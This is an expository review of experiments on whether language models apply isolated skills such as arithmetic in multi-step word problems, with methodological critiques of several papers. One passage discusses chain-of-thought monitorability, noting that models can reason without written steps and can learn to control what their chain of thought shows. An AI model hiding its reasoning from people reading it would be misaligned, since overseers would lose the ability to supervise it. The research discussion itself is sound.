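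The few-shot results partly answer the objection about replay, because the solved examples in those prompts showed the new steps in word problems. If the model had the skill and was only following the wrong habit, a few examples might have been enough to change that habit. But on the longer numbers, skill-trained LLaMA-2 did no better with the examples (13.61%) than without them (13.76%), and neither did Mistral (22.11% with, 22.45% without). Huang and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot replace training on word-problem solutions that show the new steps.

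The reply is only partial because fine-tuning may have made the models less responsive to examples in a prompt, after eight passes through data that trained them to answer word problems in one way. The baseline models gained little from the examples either. LLaMA-2 fell from 13.60% to 12.76%, and Mistral rose from 20.41% to 21.60%. It is also unclear from the scores whether the skill-trained models ignored the demonstrated steps or copied them and made mistakes.

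A better control would be to replay only word problems that need no complex multiplication. The model could then keep practicing planning without seeing complex products written in one step, which is the habit the exercises were meant to replace. If the model then wrote out partial products in word problems, replay was what had prevented it, and if it still did not, the objection would be much weaker. Addition offers another check. The exercises and the replayed solutions both write sums in one step, so replay does not train against the skill, and the accuracy of additions inside word problems would measure transfer without this confound.

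### Four outcomes for a single calculation

Format and correctness together give four possible outcomes each time a model has to do a complex multiplication in a word problem:

| How the model multiplies | Result correct | Result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With partial products | It uses the new method successfully | It has adopted the layout but makes errors within it |
| In one step | It did not need the new method, or its direct multiplication has improved | It does not use the new method where that could have helped |

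The result should be judged against the numbers that the model wrote, even if an earlier mistake produced them. In the milk problem, the skill-trained model first gets 405,508 ounces instead of 448,228 and then multiplies 405,508 by 949. A tester should compare its second result with 384,827,092, the product of those two numbers. (It wrote 36,545,720, so it made two separate errors.)

The clearest sign of transfer is an answer to a word problem that includes partial products and reaches the correct result, provided the model was never shown partial products in a word problem. If it was, those examples may have induced the transfer.

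If a model writes out partial products but gets the wrong result, it has learned the method but can't yet carry it out reliably. One example is Huang and colleagues' model with applied learning and no exercises. In the milk problem, it correctly splits 448,228 × 949 into 448,228 × 900, 448,228 × 40 and 448,228 × 9, but it gives the first product as 393,405,200 instead of 403,405,200 and also gets the last one wrong. It makes the same kind of error outside word problems, such as writing 18.4 × 9 as 166.6 instead of 165.6. More word problems in the new format would give it little of the arithmetic practice it lacks.

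One correct product given in a single step, like 31 × 25 = 775, isn't enough evidence that skill training helped, because the model may have been able to do this before. The test is to compare how often the baseline and the skill-trained model get such products right. If the skill-trained model is more accurate, something has transferred even though the step-by-step format has not, and a search for partial products would miss it.

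The product 911 × 637 = 545,702 belongs in the last group, a wrong result in one step. The word problem alone can't establish whether the model has the skill and failed to use it. The model still got about one in fifteen complex multiplications wrong in the exercises, and it might get this one wrong there too. Giving the same model 911 × 637 as a bare exercise would show whether it does.

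## Finding where a combined task fails

Comparing bare exercises with word problems across a whole test set gives one score for the separate skills and another for the combined task. The combined score will nearly always be lower because the combined task has more chances for error, so a tester first has to work out how large a gap to expect.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

Suppose a model succeeds at one skill 90% of the time and at another 80% of the time. If the two succeed independently, the share of two-skill problems it solves should be

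p₁ × p₂ = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

If the model solves only 0.60 of them, its accuracy is 12 points lower than expected from its error rates on the parts. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues applied this rule to pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to the first is one of the numbers in the second. Such pairs suit the measure because each half is also a standalone problem, and joining the halves takes hardly any extra planning.

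Independence fails when errors cluster. Long numbers, for example, make both a multiplication and a later addition harder, so a model may fail at both on some problems and succeed at both on others. It then solves more than 72%. Whatever the pattern of errors, the share with both steps right must lie between

p₁ + p₂ − 1 and the smaller of p₁ and p₂,

which here means between 0.70 and 0.80. A score of 0.60 is therefore at least 10 points too low even without the assumption of independence. With more steps, these limits become too wide to be of much use. For five steps at 90% each, the product is 0.59 and the limits are 0.50 and 0.90.

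Both calculations assume that the model is as accurate at each skill in the combined task as in that skill's own test. This is untrue if the combined task produces harder inputs, as the milk problem does. The tester should measure the second skill on the inputs that a correct first step produces, because otherwise a shortfall on the combined task may only mean that the separate test was too easy.

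Small tests can also produce a shortfall by chance. With 100 questions for each part and 100 for the whole, the margin of error on the 12-point shortfall is about 13 points. With 400 questions in each test, it is about 6 points.

The compositionality gap compares answers problem by problem, so it doesn't need the product rule. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but gets the combination wrong. In one of its tasks, the model must add 100 to a number and double the result. If the number is 7, the first step turns 7 into 107 and the second turns 107 into 214. The example counts towards the gap if the model gets both steps right but can't go from 7 to 214.

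Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022 by asking models in the GPT-3 family questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required recalling two facts in sequence. The 2025 paper found that the gap persists in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks.

The gap and the shortfall can differ on the same data. Suppose a model gets both parts right on 72 of 100 problems and solves 57 of those 72 when the parts are combined. The gap is 15 problems, which is 15% of the total or 21% of the 72, so a paper should state which denominator it uses. If the model also solves three problems where it had failed a part, its combined score is 60 and the shortfall from 72 is 12.

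Neither number shows where the combined task failed, because the model may have planned badly, dropped a step or used a worse method than in the separate test. The models in the 2025 paper also see plain input-output pairs as prompts, so they have to find the intermediate value without writing it down. The measured gap might shrink or disappear if they could write out their steps.

### Supplying the solution step by step

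A tester can locate the failure by supplying part of the solution and checking whether the model can finish it. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a systematic procedure called scaffolding. One of its examples is a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She therefore uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, has 16 − 7 = 9 left and earns 9 × 2 = $18.

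A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each problem into K steps, answers each step and writes K − 1 new versions of the problem. Version j contains the answers to the first j steps. No version contains the answer to the last step, which would give away the solution. An and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B could solve every version, which should remove most faulty splits.

The model under test first tries the original problem. If it fails, it tries the new versions, and the smallest j with which it succeeds is the minimum scaffolding level, k. The value of k is 0 if the model solves the problem without help and −1 if it fails every version.

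They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite 3.3 families, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Problems kept | Average steps | Solved without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,176 of 1,319 | 3.9 | 78.4–93.6% |
| ToT Arithmetic | Calculations with dates and times | 1,448 of 1,850 | 4.6 | 18.2–46.1% |
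| Math-Hard | Competition mathematics | 773 of 1,324 | 5.5 | 25.4–46.4% |

Models with similar scores often failed on different kinds of problems. Qwen2.5-3B solved 31.8% of ToT Arithmetic and Granite-3.3-8B solved 32.5%. On 61 problems that needed two unit conversions, two calculations with durations and an answer in JSON (a structured text format), Qwen solved 45.9% and Granite 21.3% without help. Granite did better on 65 scheduling problems, one of which asks how many half-hour meetings are possible in the hours when two people are both free. Even with all the help available, Qwen failed 23.1% of these problems and Granite 7.7%.

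A model might also succeed on a new version just because the wording has changed. An and colleagues tested this with three of the models by replacing the supplied answers with uninformative placeholders in versions the models had solved. The models then solved only 7.6–14.4% of these altered versions, so most of the benefit came from the supplied answers.

Identifying the skill at fault from k is harder, because the help always starts from the first step. Suppose a model fails the egg problem when given the 7 but succeeds when also given the 9. An and colleagues interpret this as an inability to subtract in combination with multiplication, but a model that can't work out 16 − 7 at all would behave the same way. To distinguish the two, the tester would have to ask for 16 − 7 separately, or supply the 9 and not the 7.

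The same problem affects one of their arguments that failures come from interactions between skills. On ToT Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given the overlapping hours and 44% when also given the number of possible meetings. The model counted meetings correctly only 29% of the time in isolation, so supplying the count should help whether or not the skills interact.

This method can also miss failures at the last step, since no version of a problem supplies that step. In many ToT Arithmetic problems, the last step is writing the answer in JSON, which Llama-3.2-3B got right only 38% of the time in isolation. With all the help available, the model failed 59% of the 61 unit problems. An and colleagues class such problems as intractable, but some of these failures may be formatting errors.

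They also conclude that isolated tests systematically overestimate how well a model can use its skills together. Their figures allow a check with the product rule. For the 61 unit problems, the expected score is the product of five isolated accuracies:

| Model | Product of the isolated accuracies | Solved without help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 9.8% |
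| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 13.1% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 2% | 9.8% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11% | 21.3% |

All six models scored higher than the rule predicts, so these results show no shortfall from combining the skills. Clustered errors could explain the higher scores, because every model scored below its accuracy on its weakest skill. These 61 problems may also be easier than most in the benchmark, while the isolated accuracies are averages over all of it.

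Some of the isolated questions were probably poor tests. The models got only 11–29% of the questions on extracting quantities from a text, yet they solved at least 78% of GSM8K, where every problem requires this skill. One extraction step is to determine how many eggs the ducks in a story lay each day, which nobody could do without the story. An isolated question has to include all the information required to answer it, so if these questions left out the story, the low scores are unsurprising.

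To test for skill transfer, the procedure would be most useful if run both before and after skill training. If a model has begun to use its better multiplication in word problems, there should be fewer problems after training that it can solve only when given the product.

### Scoring the skill inside the solution

Scaffolded tests still score the model on its final answer. Huang and colleagues also extracted each arithmetic segment from the solutions and calculated the share that were correct. A short program can do this by finding every expression of the form a × b = c and recalculating the result from the numbers the model wrote.

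Their example about a teacher's pay illustrates how much a final score hides. Jill works 38 weeks a year, with 32 hours a week of teaching at $631 an hour and 15 hours a week of coaching at $30 an hour. The skill-trained model's answer contains five calculations:

| Calculation as written | Correct result from the same numbers |
|---|---|
| 38 × 32 = 1,304 | 1,216 |
| 1,304 × 631 = 800,800 | 822,824 |
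| 15 × 38 = 570 | 570 |
| 570 × 30 = 17,100 | 17,100 |
| 17,100 + 800,800 = 802,900 | 817,900 |

The answer is wrong, but two of the five calculations are right and so is the plan.

The score depends on what counts as one segment. A model that writes out partial products splits one multiplication into several segments, most of them easy, which raises its share of correct segments even if it gets no more products right. Counting each original multiplication once, by its final result, makes the comparison fair.

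A worthless solution can also get a perfect segment score. In a physics question, Huang and colleagues' fully trained model multiplies a speed of 24 m/s by an acceleration of 9.81 m/s² and calls the result a speed. It splits the product correctly and gets the right number, 235.44, but a speed multiplied by an acceleration is not a speed.

To remove the influence of planning, the tester can supply a correct solution up to the calculation and score only what comes next. For the sprint problem, the prompt would include the question, the step 3 × 4 = 12 and the start of the next sentence, ending with "12 × 43.5 =". Together with a bare exercise and the model's own full solution, this gives three attempts at the same calculation:

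| Bare exercise | In a supplied solution | In its own solution | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the skill for these numbers |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It has the skill but does not use it in word problems |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Its own plan or an earlier mistake leads it astray |

Diagnosing these tendencies takes many problems, because on a single problem any of the three patterns could come from an occasional slip. The supplied text must not contain partial products, since these would demonstrate the format the model is supposed to produce unaided. The test also can't show that the model would have reached this calculation without help.

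People can classify whole answers instead. Huang and colleagues had at least three evaluators judge each answer and reassessed it if they disagreed. The evaluators used four categories and assigned the first that applied:

1. Atomic skill error, such as a wrong multiplication.
2. Question misunderstood, where the model uses the wrong value.
3. Reasoning error.
4. Correct, in both the reasoning and the answer.

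The order matters because an answer can have several faults. If a model misunderstands the question and also multiplies wrongly, this scheme records only a skill error. Huang and colleagues found that most of the untrained model's errors were skill errors, and they concluded that weak atomic skills were masking superior reasoning. The order makes such a high share of skill errors more likely. After their two-stage training, a few of the skill errors became misunderstandings or reasoning errors, as one would expect if those answers had contained both faults from the start. But most of the errors became correct answers, so the arithmetic must often have been the only fault.

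A better way to count is to correct the arithmetic and see whether the answer becomes right. In Jill's case, correcting each result and carrying the new numbers forward gives 767,296 + 17,100 = 784,396, the correct salary, so only the arithmetic was wrong. Adding the share of answers this fixes to the share already right gives an estimate of the share of problems the model would solve if it calculated perfectly.

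### Keeping an operation out of multi-step training

All of these tests examine a finished model, which may have learned to use the skill in word problems before it did the exercises. An experimenter can rule this out by controlling the training data. The model practises one operation only in isolation, and several others both in isolation and in multi-step problems. The experimenter then tests it on multi-step problems that include the operation it practised only in isolation. Lake and Baroni's experiment with "jump" had this design.

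The experimenter should compare this score with the model's score on chains of the same length that contain only familiar operations. Otherwise, a model that can't handle long chains would appear unable to use the held-out operation. Some operations are also harder than others, so the experimenter should repeat the experiment, holding out a different operation each time, and compare each operation's score when held out with its score when included.

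This method applies strictly only to models trained from scratch. LLaMA-2's pretraining data already included many examples of multiplication, so Huang and colleagues held out only a particular way of writing it. An invented operation would be a stricter test for a pretrained model. One could define "a blended with b" as 2a + b, train the model on bare examples, and then test it on word problems that use the phrase. Success would still depend partly on the model's existing ability to double and add, but the model could not have learned the phrase from earlier word problems.

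### Limits of judging by the written format

Huang and colleagues look for partial products in an answer, which works only if the model writes down the method it uses. They acknowledge that their approach covers only skills visible in the response and that hidden skills might help too.

This is more of a concern with newer models. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a model is harder to supervise by reading its reasoning when it can reason well without a written chain of thought. Some changes in architecture improve this ability, and so does lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought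 monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written steps after fine-tuning.

LLaMA-2 was poor at complex multiplication before skill training, so it stood to benefit from writing out the partial products if it could. A model that can do the same multiplications directly doesn't need partial products, so their absence from its answers would be almost no evidence about transfer.

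OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought shows. If a model can omit or include steps on request, whether a step appears depends partly on the instructions and less on whether the calculation needs it.

Written steps may also have little to do with the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer) from faithfulness (whether the text reflects the reasoning the model used). A correct set of partial products provides coverage but does not show that the model used them to reach its answer. The paper leaves faithfulness to separate evaluations.

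In one of Huang and colleagues' physics examples, the fully trained model writes (1.105 × 20 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.0451 × 273) = 8.314. The expression equals about 0.0000018, while 8.314 is the gas constant, which is common in physics textbooks. The model almost certainly recalled the constant rather than calculating the result, and wrote it after an expression that looked suitable.

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one of them. If the model has written 12 × 43.5 = 480 + 36 + 6, the experimenter replaces 480 with 580 and lets it continue. A model that relies on its written steps will arrive at 622. If it still writes 522, it either got the product in another way or noticed the error and corrected it. The experimenter can search the continuation for a correction to tell these apart, though a model might make one without mentioning it. Over many problems,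 the share of answers that follow the altered step measures reliance on the new method more directly than checking whether the model writes in the method's format.

Greedy decoding can also miss a method that the model uses only occasionally, so the tester should sample several answers to each problem before concluding that the model never uses it.

### The comparison arms of a transfer test

None of these measurements can show that the exercises caused a change unless the experiment includes suitable comparison models. A sound test would have at least seven arms, all starting from the same model:

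| Arm | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Records the starting level |
| Word problems | The word problems used for replay, seen equally often | Isolates the effect of replay |
| Unrelated exercises | The same word problems plus exercises in another skill, such as sorting names | Isolates the effect of extra training of any kind |
| Skill training | The same word problems plus exercises in the atomic skill | Tests for spontaneous transfer |
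| Applied learning | Word problems rewritten to show the skill | Isolates the effect of seeing the skill in use |
| Unrelated exercises, then applied learning | Both in turn | Isolates the effect of a longer training run |
| Skill training, then applied learning | Both in turn | Tests for induced transfer |

Huang and colleagues included versions of five of these arms, but neither of the two with unrelated exercises. Those two matter because Krishna and colleagues found that even training on customer reviews raised a model's GSM8K score. The unrelated exercises should match the real ones in number and answer length.

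Spontaneous transfer is the difference between the skill-training arm and the third arm, and the difference between the last two arms is the evidence for induced transfer. The experimenter should calculate both differences zero-shot on the same test problems, separately for problems that need the trained skill and problems that don't. A gain only on problems that need the skill would be much stronger evidence of transfer than a gain on both kinds, which would suggest better planning or a better answer format.

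Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can't show whether a difference of two or three points comes from the exercises or from the order of the training examples. The extra runs are affordable for models with 7 billion parameters. Correcting the arithmetic in every arm's answers, as in Jill's case, would also help, because the resulting score is the most that better calculation could achieve. If that score is only a few points above the baseline, even perfect transfer would barely change the result, and the experimenter needs harder problems.

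## When isolated training does help

Huang and colleagues' exercises raised accuracy in complex multiplication by 70 points but raised word-problem scores by a few points at most. Other researchers got better results from training operations in isolation. They used different models and tasks, but they also trained differently. Their exercises had the same format as the combined task, and their most successful models also practised on combined tasks that did not conflict with the exercises.

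### Arithmetic first, word problems second

In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) trained models on arithmetic first and then on word problems. They generated 1.3 million arithmetic exercises with a program, following Liu and Low's method but adding fractions and percentages. Each exercise has two numbers of up to seven digits, as in "Solve 90352 - 19621", and the program samples short numbers often enough that long ones do not dominate.

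The models were FlanT5 from Google and GPT2 from OpenAI, in several sizes below a billion parameters. They trained on the exercises for two passes, then on one of two sets of word problems. The small set has 6,961 GSM8K training problems with their original solutions. For the large set, Mistral 7B wrote 64 solutions to each of these problems, and the researchers kept about 175,000 distinct solutions that reached the correct answer. The baseline models trained on the same word problems without the exercises.

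| Model | Word problems | GSM8K, baseline | GSM8K, exercises first | MultiArith, baseline | MultiArith, exercises first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Large | Small set | 12.9% | 17.1% | 28.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT2-Large | Small set | 8.5% | 7.1% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| FlanT5-Large | Large set | 22.4% | 27.7% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT2-Large | Large set | 19.9% | 24.3% | 52.8% | 75.0% |

All five models improved on MultiArith, an easier benchmark of 180 problems that need only basic operations, whichever set of word problems they trained on. The gains are probably larger there because the planning is easier, so a wrong calculation is more often the only error in an answer. By Wang's rule of thumb, FlanT5-Large's gain of 4.2 points on GSM8K exceeds its margin of about 2 points, while GPT2-Large's loss of 1.4 points is within its margin.

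These models made mistakes in very simple sums. In one GSM8K problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. Without the exercises, FlanT5-Large writes 6 + 38 = 42 and then 38 + 42 = 74, getting both sums wrong. With them, it writes the correct answers, 44 and 82. LLaMA-2 had less to gain on the original GSM8K from better arithmetic.

Gangwar and colleagues also measured arithmetic inside word problems separately from planning. For each calculation in the GSM8K test solutions, they gave the model the question and the correct solution up to the equals sign, then checked the number it wrote next. Models trained on the exercises did 11.7% better on average. Even the GPT2 models trained on the small set made fewer arithmetic errors.

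GPT2-Large therefore calculated better but solved slightly fewer problems. In the formula r × pᵏ, p rose and the product fell, so if the drop is real, r (the chance of a correct plan) must have fallen. The researchers' explanation is that arithmetic training had specialized the model, and a few thousand word problems were too few to readapt it. The gain on the large set and LLaMA-2's loss of 2.9 points on the original GSM8K after Huang and colleagues' skill training both fit this explanation. Accuracy on the supplied solutions levelled off after two passes through the arithmetic exercises, and further passes left GSM8K scores unchanged or lower.

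Some of the 1.3 million exercises will contain the same calculations that the test problems require. Gangwar and colleagues removed these, except those with single-digit numbers, and retrained two models using the large set of word problems. FlanT5-Base's score on GSM8K fell from 21.4% to 21.2%, and GPT2's fell from 19.6% to 19.4%, so memorized test calculations do not explain the gains.

The experiment lacks a comparison model that first trained on unrelated exercises, which matters because Krishna and colleagues found that training on even customer reviews can raise a GSM8K score. Unrelated training might improve the layout or length of an answer, but it seems less likely to help a model complete "38 + 44 =" in a solution that someone else has planned.

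The format of the exercises is an important difference from Huang and colleagues' experiment. Gangwar and colleagues' exercises apparently give the result directly, as GSM8K solutions do, so the model learns to continue "38 + 6 =" with 44 in both. Huang and colleagues' models practised partial products in the exercises but one-step products in the replayed word problems. Gangwar and colleagues' result counts as spontaneous transfer because none of their word problems shows a new way of calculating, but this transfer is easier because the model only has to get a familiar step right more often.

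### Exercises mixed into general training

Training on word problems after the exercises may have helped too, but a further experiment suggests that this order is not essential. Gangwar and colleagues trained GPT2-Large on the Tülu 3 mixture, about 900,000 examples of conversation, programming, mathematics and other tasks, with and without the arithmetic exercises mixed in. They then tested both versions with four solved examples in the prompt:

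| Test | Mixture alone | Mixture with exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| ASDiv (varied word problems) | 24.5% | 36.9% |
| SVAMP (word problems designed to defeat shortcuts) | 19.9% | 28.1% |
| MAWPS (a collection of five sets of word problems) | 30.3% | 43.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning outside mathematics) | 19.0% | 18.0% |

The gain on GSM8K is too small to distinguish from chance, but scores on the other three sets of word problems rose by 8 to 13 points. The largest gain was on a part of MAWPS that needs only addition and subtraction, where the score rose from 11.9% to 36.7%. On problems with several simultaneous equations, the score fell from 6.8% to 4.8%. Isolated practice evidently helped most on word problems that required little beyond calculation.

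The exercises made the training text about a tenth longer. When the researchers removed a tenth of the other examples to compensate, the scores on ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS stayed high (36.3%, 29.7% and 47.1%), but GSM8K fell to 12.6%, below the score without exercises. The researchers conclude that arithmetic exercises cannot replace examples that develop broader reasoning. That conclusion rests on one training run for each mixture.

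They also argue that the exercises make a model more robust to changed numbers. They tested this on 100 GSM8K problems, using the most common of eight sampled answers. When the numbers changed, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.5% without the exercises and from 22.0% to 16.3% with them. The relative losses are 44% and 26%, but the absolute losses are 6.8 and 5.7 points, which hardly differ for a test of 100 problems.

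*Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (2026) reports substantial reasoning gains in small models from only about 700 basic arithmetic samples. That number could hardly teach a model much arithmetic, so the training probably changed how the models set out their reasoning. This would be a different effect from the transfer of an arithmetic skill.

### Single operations on strings of letters

For stricter control over what a model has practised, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, built an artificial task from strings of six Greek letters and five operations:

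- Reverse the string.
- Substitute letters in fixed pairs, such as α for β and β for α.
- Duplicate every letter.
- Remove consecutive repeats.
- Rotate the string by moving its first letter to the end.

Starting from αβγ, the chain "duplicate, reverse, substitute" gives ααββγγ, then γγββαα, then δδααββ. In the version with written steps, the model writes down the string and the remaining operations at each step. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, either on 5,000 single operations or on about 1,670 three-step chains, which contain the same number of operations. The scores are averages over three training runs:

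| Training | Written steps | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

A model that had practised only single operations solved most three-step chains, provided it wrote out the steps. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous transfer if the prompt included a solved chain, as it probably did in the main tests. The main scores for the model trained on three-step chains are identical to those it got with one example in a separate comparison. Without the example, that model scored 82.5% on seven-step chains instead of 88.9%. Liang and colleagues did not report this comparison for the model trained on single operations, which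 had the most to learn from an example.

Qwen3-4B may also have known the operations already, because there is no score from before training to rule this out. After training on three-step chains in which parts of a fifth of the steps had been altered or deleted, it still solved 90.7% of seven-step chains. The training may have taught it mainly how to lay out its steps, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with randomized digits.

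The fall from 91.8% to 22.3% is much steeper than the product rule would suggest. If all steps were equally hard and errors independent, 91.8% on three steps would mean 97.2% accuracy per step, and the model would solve 77% of nine-step chains. Its actual score implies only 84.6% per step, so steps in long chains are harder. The model has to keep track of up to nine operations, whereas its training examples had one. Each duplication also doubles the length of the string, so the inputs grow along the way, as they did in the milk problem.

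Training on chains was far more efficient than training on single operations. After training on a tenth of the three-step chains (about 170 chains, or 500 operations), the model solved 91.9% of three-step tests and 58.7% of seven-step tests. When it was instead trained on ten times as many operations, one at a time, it did no better on three-step tests and solved only 36.3% of seven-step tests.

### An operation practised only alone

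Liang and colleagues also kept one operation out of multi-step training, as Lake and Baroni had done with "jump". The model trained on 4,000 single operations, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains, and one of the five operations never appeared in a chain. They repeated this for each operation, using written steps:

| Operation kept out of the chains | 3-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|
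| Reverse | 99.5% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| Remove repeats | 97.9% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 96.8% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 66.7% |

Without written steps, the nine-step score was 9.7% when they kept out rotation and 3.4% when they kept out duplication.

Some of the test chains may not include duplication. If the test draws all five operations equally often, about 13% of nine-step chains lack it. Even if the model solved all of those, it would have to solve about 62% of the rest to score 66.7%. So the model clearly can use an operation in a chain after practising it only in isolation. Lake and Baroni's networks almost never managed this with "jump", but they had no pretraining and wrote no intermediate steps.

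It is unclear how much the missing practice cost, because there is no model with the same mixture of training examples and nothing kept out. But the comparison with single-operation training is informative. Adding 1,000 chains raised the nine-step score from 22.3% to between 67% and 87%, although none of those chains contained the operation in question. What the model learned from them, such as carrying the string and the list of operations from step to step, evidently applied to an operation it had never seen in a chain. (The mixed training also had 7,800 operations in total instead of 5,000, which could account for a little of the gain.)

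To find out whether the written record mattered, Liang and colleagues removed the input string and the list of remaining operations from each step and retrained these models. The average score fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step chains and from 91.6% to 89.3% on five-step chains, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains. The models could still look up the operations in the question and the string in the previous step, but they now had to work out how far they had got. This was apparently difficult on chains longer than the five steps they had trained on.

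### A bound on the final error

Liang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the final error from the errors in the separate steps. It uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The loss is 0 if the model is certain of the correct token and grows as the probability falls. Risk is average loss. For a task with T steps, and leaving aside the effect of limited training data, the limit is

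R(final) ≤ C × (R₁ + … + R_T + d₁ + … + d_T), where C = B × k / log 2.

- R(final) is the risk on the final answer when the model works through the whole task by itself.
- Rᵢ is the risk on the kind of examples the model trained on for step i.
- dᵢ measures the mismatch between those examples and step i as it occurs in the task. It is the largest difference in risk that any model of the type considered could show between the two.
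- k is the number of tokens in a step, and B is a cap on the loss for one token.

The constant C does not depend on the number of steps and comes from an argument about the first mistake. If the model writes a wrong token, it gave the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2) / k on average over the step's k tokens. The chance of a mistake in a step is therefore at most k / log 2 times the risk in that step. Until the first mistake, the model's text is identical to the correct solution, so only its risk on correct inputs matters. After a mistake, the bound uses the worst possible loss, B. The formula sums over steps because the chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances for each step.

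With limited data, the bound has another term that grows with √(T / n), where n is the number of training examples per step. Analysing each step separately would give T / √n. The term is smaller here because one model performs all the steps, so their examples can be pooled into a single sample.

In general, the risk of a wrong final answer cannot be kept well below the sum of the risks at each step. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which a mistake at any step always makes the answer wrong. If each of T steps fails independently with probability p, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. For nine steps and a 1% failure rate, that is 8.6%, close to the sum of 9%.

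A bound of this kind does not promise high accuracy. It only limits how bad the result can be, and the limit is often too high to be useful. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound is informative only if

R₁ + … + R_T + d₁ + … + d_T < (log 2) / k.

For nine steps of ten tokens each, the average risk per step would have to be below about 0.0077 even with no mismatch, which corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 99.2%. A model can do well without meeting this condition, so the experiments agree with the theory only broadly.

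For word problems, the mismatch is the more serious difficulty. An exercise starts with "12 × 43.5", whereas in the sprint problem the same calculation follows a story and an earlier step. A model could get every exercise right and still fail at these calculations in word problems, so d could be almost as large as B, leaving no guarantee. A large d doesn't predict failure either, because it describes the worst model of its type, not the one being tested. Word problems also include steps where the model must decide what to calculate next. Bare exercises don't include these steps, so low risk on the exercises leaves part of the sum unknown.

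In their GSM8K experiments, Liang and colleagues trained models on complete word problems, so they did not test isolated skills. LLaMA-2 scored 39.1% after training with written steps and 8.2% after training without them, which supports using written steps.

### Training one mathematical ability and testing others

Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, use "atomic" for much broader abilities. They divide mathematics into algebra, geometry, analysis and topology, and reasoning into understanding concepts, reasoning forward in formal language and finding counterexamples. They leave out calculation because they consider it hard to separate from reasoning and better left to tools. Their experiments therefore test whether training one ability affects another, not whether a single operation transfers to a task that contains it.

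They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialized in mathematics, on one field at a time. These are the changes on the harder problems, in percentage points:

| Training field | Algebra | Analysis | Geometry | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +4.5 | +5.0 | +5.6 | +8.9 |
| Analysis | +1.2 | −1.6 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Geometry | +2.9 | −7.0 | +4.1 | +7.5 |
| Topology | −0.8 | −7.3 | +3.7 | +5.7 |

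The geometry column uses the starting score of 51.9% from the paper's main results. The paper's comparison starts from 53.4%, which is the topology score and probably a copying error. The same error affects the easier geometry problems, where the paper reports a 13.6-point gain from algebra training. With the starting score from the main results, that gain is 8.4 points, and training on geometry itself brings no gain.

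Algebra training improved scores on the harder problems in all four fields. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to basic reasoning skills that the other fields also need. With a second model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, algebra training again raised every score in the other three fields, but only by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Training on geometry or topology lowered scores in analysis, so practising one ability can damage another.

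Training on definitions, using only fill-in-the-blank questions about mathematical concepts, raised the model's score on formal reasoning from 34.4% to 53.5%. Counterexample training raised it to 50.3%, and training on formal reasoning itself raised it only to 53.7%. Since three such different kinds of practice had nearly the same effect, a common cause is more likely than the transfer of a particular ability. One possible cause is that the model learned the required answer format, since the scoring looked for an exact match inside a box. Training a comparison model on unrelated exercises would help settle this.

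The reported gain of 9.9 points in judging statements with counterexamples is also doubtful. The paper calculates it from a baseline of 30.2%, but elsewhere gives that figure as the model's score on a different measure. The baseline on the same measure is 38.3%, which makes the gain 1.8 points.

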